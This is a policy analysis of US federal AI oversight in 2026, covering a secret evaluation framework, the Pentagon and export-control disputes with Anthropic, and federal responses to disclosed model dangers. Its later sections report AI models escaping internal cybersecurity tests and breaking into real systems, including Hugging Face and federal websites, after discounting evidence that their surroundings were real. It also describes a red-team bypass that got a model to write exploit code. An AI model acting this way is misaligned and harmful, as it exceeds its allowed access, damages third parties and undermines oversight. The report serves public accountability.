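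There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. Neither reason applies to keeping the procedure secret, including how a company applies, who decides, how long it takes and who qualifies as a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

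Smaller developers have a more practical complaint, which is that companies that know the procedure can plan their releases around it while others may lose weeks. Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". The administration had justified light regulation partly as a way to protect startups from large competitors, so it should have taken this objection seriously. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticized the secrecy, and in September Semafor reported that a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework's release.

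Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as authoritarian uses of government power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a program it has not seen and that companies cannot know what the government expects of them. The group did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds.

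*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government's first response ran to 132 pages and revealed very little. In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower request covering the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the trusted partners' identities and the legal authority for both programs. On 30 October the government refused that request in a letter withholding all 30 records, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that the administration declined to produce key documents despite the September agreement.

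An index attached to the letter is the best public source on the framework so far. It lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The government claims three exemptions for the document, which cover classified information, information that other statutes keep secret, and privileged internal documents.

The claim about classified information fits poorly with the official's statement in August, unless part of the framework was classified from the start or someone classified it later. The privilege claim looks weak for a finished policy, because courts generally let agencies withhold internal deliberations but not the rules they have adopted. The government had also shown the framework to several companies. A judge may still accept one of the other exemptions.

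The index also lists a 24 May draft of the executive order, from three days after the canceled ceremony. According to the index, the draft includes a discussion of authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department's legal advisers. Officials were evidently considering what the law allowed, but the public has not seen their conclusions.

### Who has taken part

The White House has published no list of participants, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it announced no agreements after the August meeting. The known cases come mostly from the companies:

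| Company | Known involvement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commented on the draft framework and attended the August meeting. Released Mythos 5.1 only to US organizations while coordinating wider access with the government. |
| OpenAI | Commented on the draft and attended the meeting. Showed GPT-5.6 to officials before its preview on 26 June, which it limited to a small group at their request. |
| Google | Commented on the draft and met officials about the framework. Gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, as it announced on 21 July. |
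| Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | Attended the August meeting. |

The OpenAI and Google cases came before the framework existed, so they show that companies were willing to cooperate but not that they had joined the formal process. For OpenAI, cooperation meant a limited launch, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The company released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had cleared it to do so. Officials have not said whether their tests found a problem or they only wanted more time.

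Developers that publish their models' weights may fall outside the process. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose code is not public, although sources told Axios that officials and companies discussed open-source models at the August meeting. An exemption would be a serious gap because developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, whereas they can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers.

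### American testers before British ones

In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, whose director acknowledged that it lacked access.

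A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. Asked why the United States should go first, the official answered, "Because they're American companies". The request is consistent with the order, under which the government may get a model before "other trusted partners" do. An industry source had raised the problem in May, asking Axios whether early access for Washington would keep companies from sharing models with allies that wanted to run their own tests.

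If a model can break into important systems, a government has good reason to want its own systems repaired before more people can use the model. But the better-funded British institute might find flaws that the Americans miss. It also publishes more than CAISI does, so if British testers get a model late or not at all, the public may lose the main government check on what the developer discloses. A short delay would do little harm, but the administration has set no public limit on how long the British must wait.

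### Reversal, repair or continuity

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) called the order a "notable departure" for an administration that had put innovation first. That description has some merit, since Vance had played down safety in Paris and the White House now wanted to examine models before companies released them. The White House also changed course because a developer had disclosed a danger, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the administration was unwilling to act on such disclosures.

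The Brennan Center (2026), a liberal legal institute, saw the order as a smaller change that tried to reconcile opposition to regulation with national security risks the government could not ignore. The order's text supports this reading better, because Trump responded only to the one danger that Anthropic had demonstrated.

Trump also left the rest of his deregulation in place. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote of the almost identical May draft that the administration's policy on frontier models would go no further than voluntary cooperation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order does not mention preempting state laws or a national disclosure standard. On 1 October, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was still warning against overregulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). The White House was more flexible about the states. Semafor reported in May that the White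 House had given OpenAI approval to seek state regulation, despite the December order.

Several people who welcomed the review wanted Congress to make it compulsory. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that he "would go farther" and pointed to his bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would require the Energy Department to conduct mandatory evaluations. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, is a cosponsor. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked Congress to make the order's protections binding.

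Others, on both the left and the right, believe the review is already compulsory. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on 26 June that the order had really created an involuntary approval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, agrees and warns that a president could use a secret process to favor friendly companies or punish critics.

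Both groups rely less on the text of the order than on the Commerce Department's restriction of Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed it. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI had supported voluntary review in May and may have cooperated willingly, but it also knew what could happen to a company that displeased the government. The order itself still doesn't amount to licensing, because a developer can skip the review without breaking the law. Whether that is safe depends on which other federal powers officials are prepared to use.

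## Federal powers that remained and how they were used on AI developers

Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not repeal any statute, so officials can still pressure a developer that skips the voluntary review. At least five federal powers that could affect an AI developer remained in December 2026, though Congress created all of them for other purposes.

| Power | What officials must show | Could it stop a release inside the US? | Is it enough that a developer admits safety is unproven? |
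|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | That the information or contract serves the national defense | Hardly. It can compel answers and priority deliveries. | No, though officials could ask for the details |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the transaction | Not an ordinary domestic one | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | A misleading claim that matters to customers, or a practice likely to injure them seriously | Yes, if a judge agrees | No. Honesty makes a deception case harder. |
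| Government purchasing | For a ban, a supply chain risk as the law defines it | No | Enough for an agency to buy elsewhere, but probably not for a ban |
| Export controls | A security risk connected with foreign access | Not formally, but they did in June 2026 | Probably not by itself |

The government is publicly known to have used two of these powers, purchasing and export controls, against a frontier developer in 2026. The developer was Anthropic both times.

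### The Defense Production Act's expiry date

Commerce used the Defense Production Act's information power for its 2024 survey of AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions of the act that do not expire, and the information power is not among them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), its text for a stopgap spending law, moves the act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). If Congress does not renew the act by 11 December, Commerce will lose its power under the act to send AI companies compulsory surveys. A pending House bill would extend the act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization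 Act of 2026*.

The act also lets the president require a company to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. This power helps the government get things made but is poorly suited to keeping a model off the market. The president may use it to control a material's general distribution to civilians only if he finds the material scarce and essential to national defense. A model that its developer can offer to millions of people is hardly scarce, and an admission that nobody has proved it safe is irrelevant to that finding.

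### Emergency powers and deceptive claims

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can block or regulate transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the administration could have used the act against Anthropic in June, and finds that it would have been an even weaker legal basis than export controls. Congress has barred presidents from using the act to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. An existing emergency order on information technology would also have been a weak basis, because it is aimed at imports. The act also requires some foreign interest in the transaction, which an American company's sale to an American customer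 normally lacks.

The Federal Trade Commission can act on purely domestic sales. To prove deception, it must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Advertising a model as safe without a reasonable basis is therefore a legal risk. A company is much safer from a deception case if it writes in its system card that it cannot rule out dangerous behavior, because it has told its customers the truth.

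The commission can also act against unfair practices if it shows that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. A statement that a model cannot be proven safe does not establish that injury is likely. With stronger evidence, the commission could ask a federal judge to block a release in advance, since it can sue companies that are about to break the law. This is the clearest way to stop a domestic release under existing law, but it takes time and the commission would have to be willing. The White House had asked it to review cases that burden AI companies.

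### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An agency can choose another supplier with little justification, but it needs legal authority to ban a company's products from its systems and its contractors' work. The Pentagon claimed that authority under two statutes in its dispute with Anthropic.

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of the later court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei defended the first limit partly by arguing that frontier models, including the company's own, were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

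In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term. The legal publication Lawfare reports that Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company's cooperation. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth then apparently dropped that threat and moved to declare the company a supply chain risk. This was hard to reconcile with his earlier position that the military had to have Claude. Because he did not invoke the act, no court decided whether it could force a developer to give up its limits on use.

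Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws.

In its San Francisco lawsuit, Anthropic argued that the Defense Department's "supply chain risk" designation was arbitrary and was retaliation for the company's views on how people should use its technology. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the legal definition, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert a product. Anthropic said it had no ties to any adversary. Semafor reported that the court temporarily blocked the designation in March as "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". According to Outlook Business, Judge Rita Lin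 ruled on 27 August that the government had not adequately justified the blacklisting, although she accepted that it was entitled to deference on national security.

The Pentagon won the other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under this law can go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). In April that court declined to pause the exclusion, though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued integration into its systems presented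 a national security risk covered by the law.

The wording of the two laws may partly explain the different results. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to treat an American company as an adversary. CCIA, a technology trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

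The Pentagon had a serious reason for its position, since commanders cannot easily plan around a supplier that might refuse a lawful operation or switch off a system in use. In his June memorandum on AI in national security, Trump told agencies to buy from several suppliers and ensure that no company can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system that the military depends on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. This weakens safety because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model the military uses may need permission before fixing or withdrawing it.

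The exclusion covered only the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, so Anthropic could still offer its models to the public, and it released its most powerful models yet while the case was pending. An agency can use its purchasing power to make a company lose money and customers, but not to forbid a release. The Pentagon was also seeking fewer restrictions on a model's use in this dispute, so its victory is poor evidence that officials would use the same power to make a model safer.

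### The Fable incident

In a LawAI commentary, *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the government's next confrontation with Anthropic the "Fable incident". On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against being used for hacking. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had researchers test those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

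On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

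The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), a trusted partner had shown a bypass that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

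Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but the tests are specific enough for others to check, while the government published no evidence. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". It was unlikely to misquote CAISI, which was part of the department regulating it.

On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and he lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government early access to important models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and supply computing power for government research. It described some of this as a continuation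 of existing work, but in his letter of 26 June Lutnick cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Trump's order had made such cooperation voluntary less than four weeks earlier, and Anthropic offered it while two of its models were restricted.

When Anthropic released Fable, it said that making its safeguards perfectly resistant to such bypasses was probably impossible. Commerce imposed the restrictions only after another company had demonstrated a particular bypass.

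### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce notify a company by letter that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will use its technology. Egan writes that the department often sends such letters to chip companies, usually about specific customers, but had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but it found no precedent for extending the restriction to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

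The government also had to treat access to a model as an export. A user gets answers from the model but never receives its weights or source code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power.

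The department's best reply is the possibility of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard Law Review closely compares this to ordinary software. Export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to source code. The possibility of distillation is therefore probably not enough to make the rules apply either.

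Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". A model's weights are clearly technology, and some of its answers might be too, if they give a foreigner information needed to use controlled hacking tools. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

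Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the restrictions a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. Such suits are also difficult because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency.

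Even if Lutnick's reading was right, his letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving US citizens and permanent residents. A developer that verified its users' identities could have kept its American customers. Export rules also generally exempt software that is already public, so a developer that publishes its weights might avoid the controls entirely. Export controls therefore had the effect of a shutdown order mainly because of how Anthropic sold its models.

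These powers are much less suited to some dangers than to others. If a developer admitted that it could not show its model would stay under human control, Lutnick's second ground would not obviously apply, because such a model could do serious harm without any foreign intelligence service using it. The first ground might apply, since Commerce could call almost any frontier model an emerging technology essential to national security. But the department would still have to explain how restricting foreigners' access addresses a danger that is just as great with American users.

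### Why lawyers object to improvising

The federal government still had some legal basis for acting on AI developers after the 2025 shift. The Commerce Department took two models off the market in one evening without any statute on AI safety. But the government lacks a power designed for that purpose, and lawyers who disagree about whether the restrictions were justified still object to how the government acted without one.

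Bullock argues that even if the decision was right, it is a serious problem that officials were apparently caught by surprise. They had to rely on laws written without frontier AI in mind, and Anthropic got no due process. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick for the legal basis, the technical evidence and the criteria for restoring access. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress requires for identifying emerging technologies, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. Anthropic's competitors needed the answers as much as Congress did, because any of them could face similar restrictions.

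Without published criteria, it is also hard to tell whether the government was regulating Anthropic or retaliating against it. Rozenshtein reports that the government was said to have no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Hegseth celebrated the restriction as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Both points hint at retaliation, but Amazon's report was real, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The fairly quick settlement is also some evidence against a simple vendetta. If the government had announced a standard in advance, it would have protected the company from favoritism and avoided being suspected of it.

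Improvising lets the government act quickly. Lutnick's letter took effect the same day, whereas writing a regulation can take a year, and a working cyberweapon could be used before the public comment period ends. But Congress could authorize emergency orders and still require officials to give reasons soon afterward and let the company appeal. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute. Mayer Brown notes that even under existing law, Commerce could publish a control that specifies which technical abilities concern it.

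Officials would also need to decide how serious a bypass must be before they act. Anthropic warned that if a narrow bypass were enough, the government would have to halt nearly all new releases, because every company's safeguards have such weaknesses. It proposed a scale that would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic began drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners only after Commerce had restricted Anthropic's models.

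## What Washington did when developers disclosed dangers

Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon found a way around their safeguards. Officials had other chances to act when developers disclosed dangers themselves. Between May 2025 and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models might help people make biological weapons and had broken into outside computer systems. OpenAI also gave two models the top rating on its scale of cyberattack ability. Officials' responses to these disclosures are the best evidence of their political will, although some responses were probably private.

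### Two biological warnings in 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used on any earlier model, including filters against dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights. Its safety framework required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological and similar weapons. Anthropic said in its announcement that it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 could provide such help. In a small trial described in the system card, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The plans of those using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as the plans of those who had only the internet.

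According to the system card, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested Opus 4's ability to help with weapons, hack and act autonomously before its release. The US institute published no report on the model. The House passed its ten-year moratorium on state AI laws hours before the release, so that vote cannot have been a response to the disclosure. Twelve days after the release, Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute and kept biosecurity among its priorities, but did not mention Opus 4.

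OpenAI gave a similar warning on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk, a level meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the system could do this and had chosen the rating as a precaution. It released the product to paying customers with extra filters and monitoring.

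The renamed institute, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT agent. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the center's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. British testers examined the safeguards against biological misuse. The federal center had helped make the product safer without any legal power over it, though the flaws had little to do with the danger OpenAI had disclosed.

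These two cases are weak evidence that Washington was indifferent. Both companies reported uncertainty rather than a proven danger, and both added protections before release. A regulator with the power to block the models might well have checked the safeguards and allowed the release. But the public had to rely mostly on the companies' word that the safeguards worked. Biden's reporting duty might have given officials more detail, since its interim list of subjects included biological weapons. Whether it would have applied depends on how much computation the companies used in training, which they did not publish.

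### Models that broke into real systems

On 16 July 2026, the AI hosting company Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had notified law enforcement, and that OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible. The models had escaped an internal cybersecurity test. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and pledged to support a joint investigation.

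The public therefore first heard about the attack from the victim. OpenAI may have needed the five days to trace what had happened, but officials who relied only on developers' reports could have had to wait that long too.

In a later technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have classified the behavior as unsafe, which suggests the test ran without them. The company promised tighter network restrictions for its research, closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months before the break-in. According to Duball, company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives pushing for faster testing.

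Other developers soon reported incidents too. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases it had disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a similar case in August (CNN), and Google confirmed one in September (The Indian Express).

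Some of the affected systems belonged to the government. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by federal agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Officials could now check some of what developers reported against the records of their own websites.

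The FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face attack, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). This was the first known federal response, but it reveals little because the bureau often doesn't comment on possible investigations. A prosecution would have been difficult because federal computer crime law mainly punishes intentional break-ins, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

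Private plaintiffs acted more visibly than federal officials. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer crime law. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot use its models' autonomy as a defense. If they win, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their models, even without federal action.

### Letters and meetings in August

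In late July, members of Congress called for a government-held "kill switch" for AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). On 4 August, the White House met privately with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

The companies came to the meeting to review the voluntary testing framework, as Forlini reports, and Trump had set the deadline for that in June. The break-ins probably made the meeting more urgent.

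On the same day, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats sent the administration a letter about what they called its "unpredictable approach" to frontier AI. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports that they cited the June restrictions on Anthropic and the request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. They asked for:

- the standards for judging a model a national security risk
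- the legal authority for export control orders
- the agencies that make the decision
- what a company can do if it disagrees

Gillibrand accused the administration of failing to address security risks, but the senators also warned that sudden restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that customers choose those models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" made the problem worse. The senators had good reason to ask for clear rules, but their letter, which came two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked a company, gave officials a political reason to hesitate before restricting another American model.

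Other critics focused on the unpublished framework. On 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). An opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, also objected to the secrecy. Representative Khanna had already complained to Lutnick about the testing center's blocked reports.

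None of these letters obliged anyone to answer. Committees can subpoena testimony and documents, but the majority party controls that power, and Democrats were in the minority. They take control of both houses in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers broadly more willing to regulate but likely to move slowly.

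During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, Rugaber and colleagues report. Trump later played down the idea of working closely with China, saying he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

### The September accord

The main federal response came on 29 September, when Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. Earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". He then signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of six companies and praised their "tremendous self-policing".

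Under the one-page accord, each company promises four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes them at length:

- **Internal controls:** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
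- **An internal team:** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator:** Someone independent assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and oversee the response.

The first layer directly addresses the summer's incidents by covering misaligned behavior during training, which Trump had left out of his June order on voluntary review. But all four layers operate inside the company or under contract to it, and none requires anyone to report an incident to the government. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

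*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to the AI failures. The people involved disagreed about whether that was enough. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

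Trump justified relying on the companies by citing the complexity of their models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said. A developer's own engineers do usually understand a model better than a visiting official could, but that also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is policing itself well. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he doubted the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard wanted regulation and legal liability instead.

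Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to examine only the parts that work well. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments, so she would gain from a rule that favored accredited auditors, but her criticism is sound. Unlike the accord, Illinois's bill limits auditors' financial ties.

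In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. The Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force, partly addressed this on 3 December by agreeing deadlines with the six companies. Stan notes that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, so a senior official is now responsible for asking about progress. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. The deadline for hiring auditors is just one month earlier, so the directors may hold their first review before any auditor has reported.

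If a company falsely told its customers that it was complying with the accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still treat the statement as deceptive. Trump did not seem to have such enforcement in mind. When he listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball notes, not the FTC. The European Commission, by contrast, plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December.

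### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

"Critical" is the highest level on OpenAI's scale for dangerous abilities. Under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, a model reached that level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualified if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

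OpenAI gave this rating to GPT-6 Astra and to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it introduced in November 2026. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute published results that supported the rating, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An ordinary customer could not expect the same results, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

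Trump's June order targeted this kind of model, so the National Security Agency may well have examined both. If OpenAI complied with the White House's September request to go to American testers first, those testers had probably seen GPT-6.2 Astra before the British published. Outsiders do not know what the Americans found or whether they asked for changes.

Two days after the British report, the task force met OpenAI and the other signers. The Jerusalem Post's account of the meeting, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentions the new deadlines and a separate question about cryptography, but not the "Critical" rating. The White House did give a public judgment on cryptography, saying that AI companies' recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials can evidently assess a disclosure and announce their conclusion when they want to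 reassure people.

| Disclosure | Federal body known to be informed | Known federal response | Change in release or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 might help with weapons, May 2025 | AI Safety Institute, before release | Private testing | Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent might help with biological weapons, July 2025 | CAISI, through early access | Testers found two security flaws | OpenAI released it with extra safeguards and fixed the flaws |
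| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Law enforcement, through Hugging Face | The FBI declined to comment. The September accord covered such incidents. | OpenAI promised tighter controls on research |
| Anthropic's models entered outside systems, July to September 2026 | Not public | The September accord | No known federal restriction |
| Claude took unintended actions on real websites, October 2026 | Not public for most cases | The task force took up a related case, and three agencies published voluntary practices | Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal evaluations |
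| OpenAI rated two models "Critical", autumn 2026 | Not public | None public | No known federal restriction |

### Why officials did not go further

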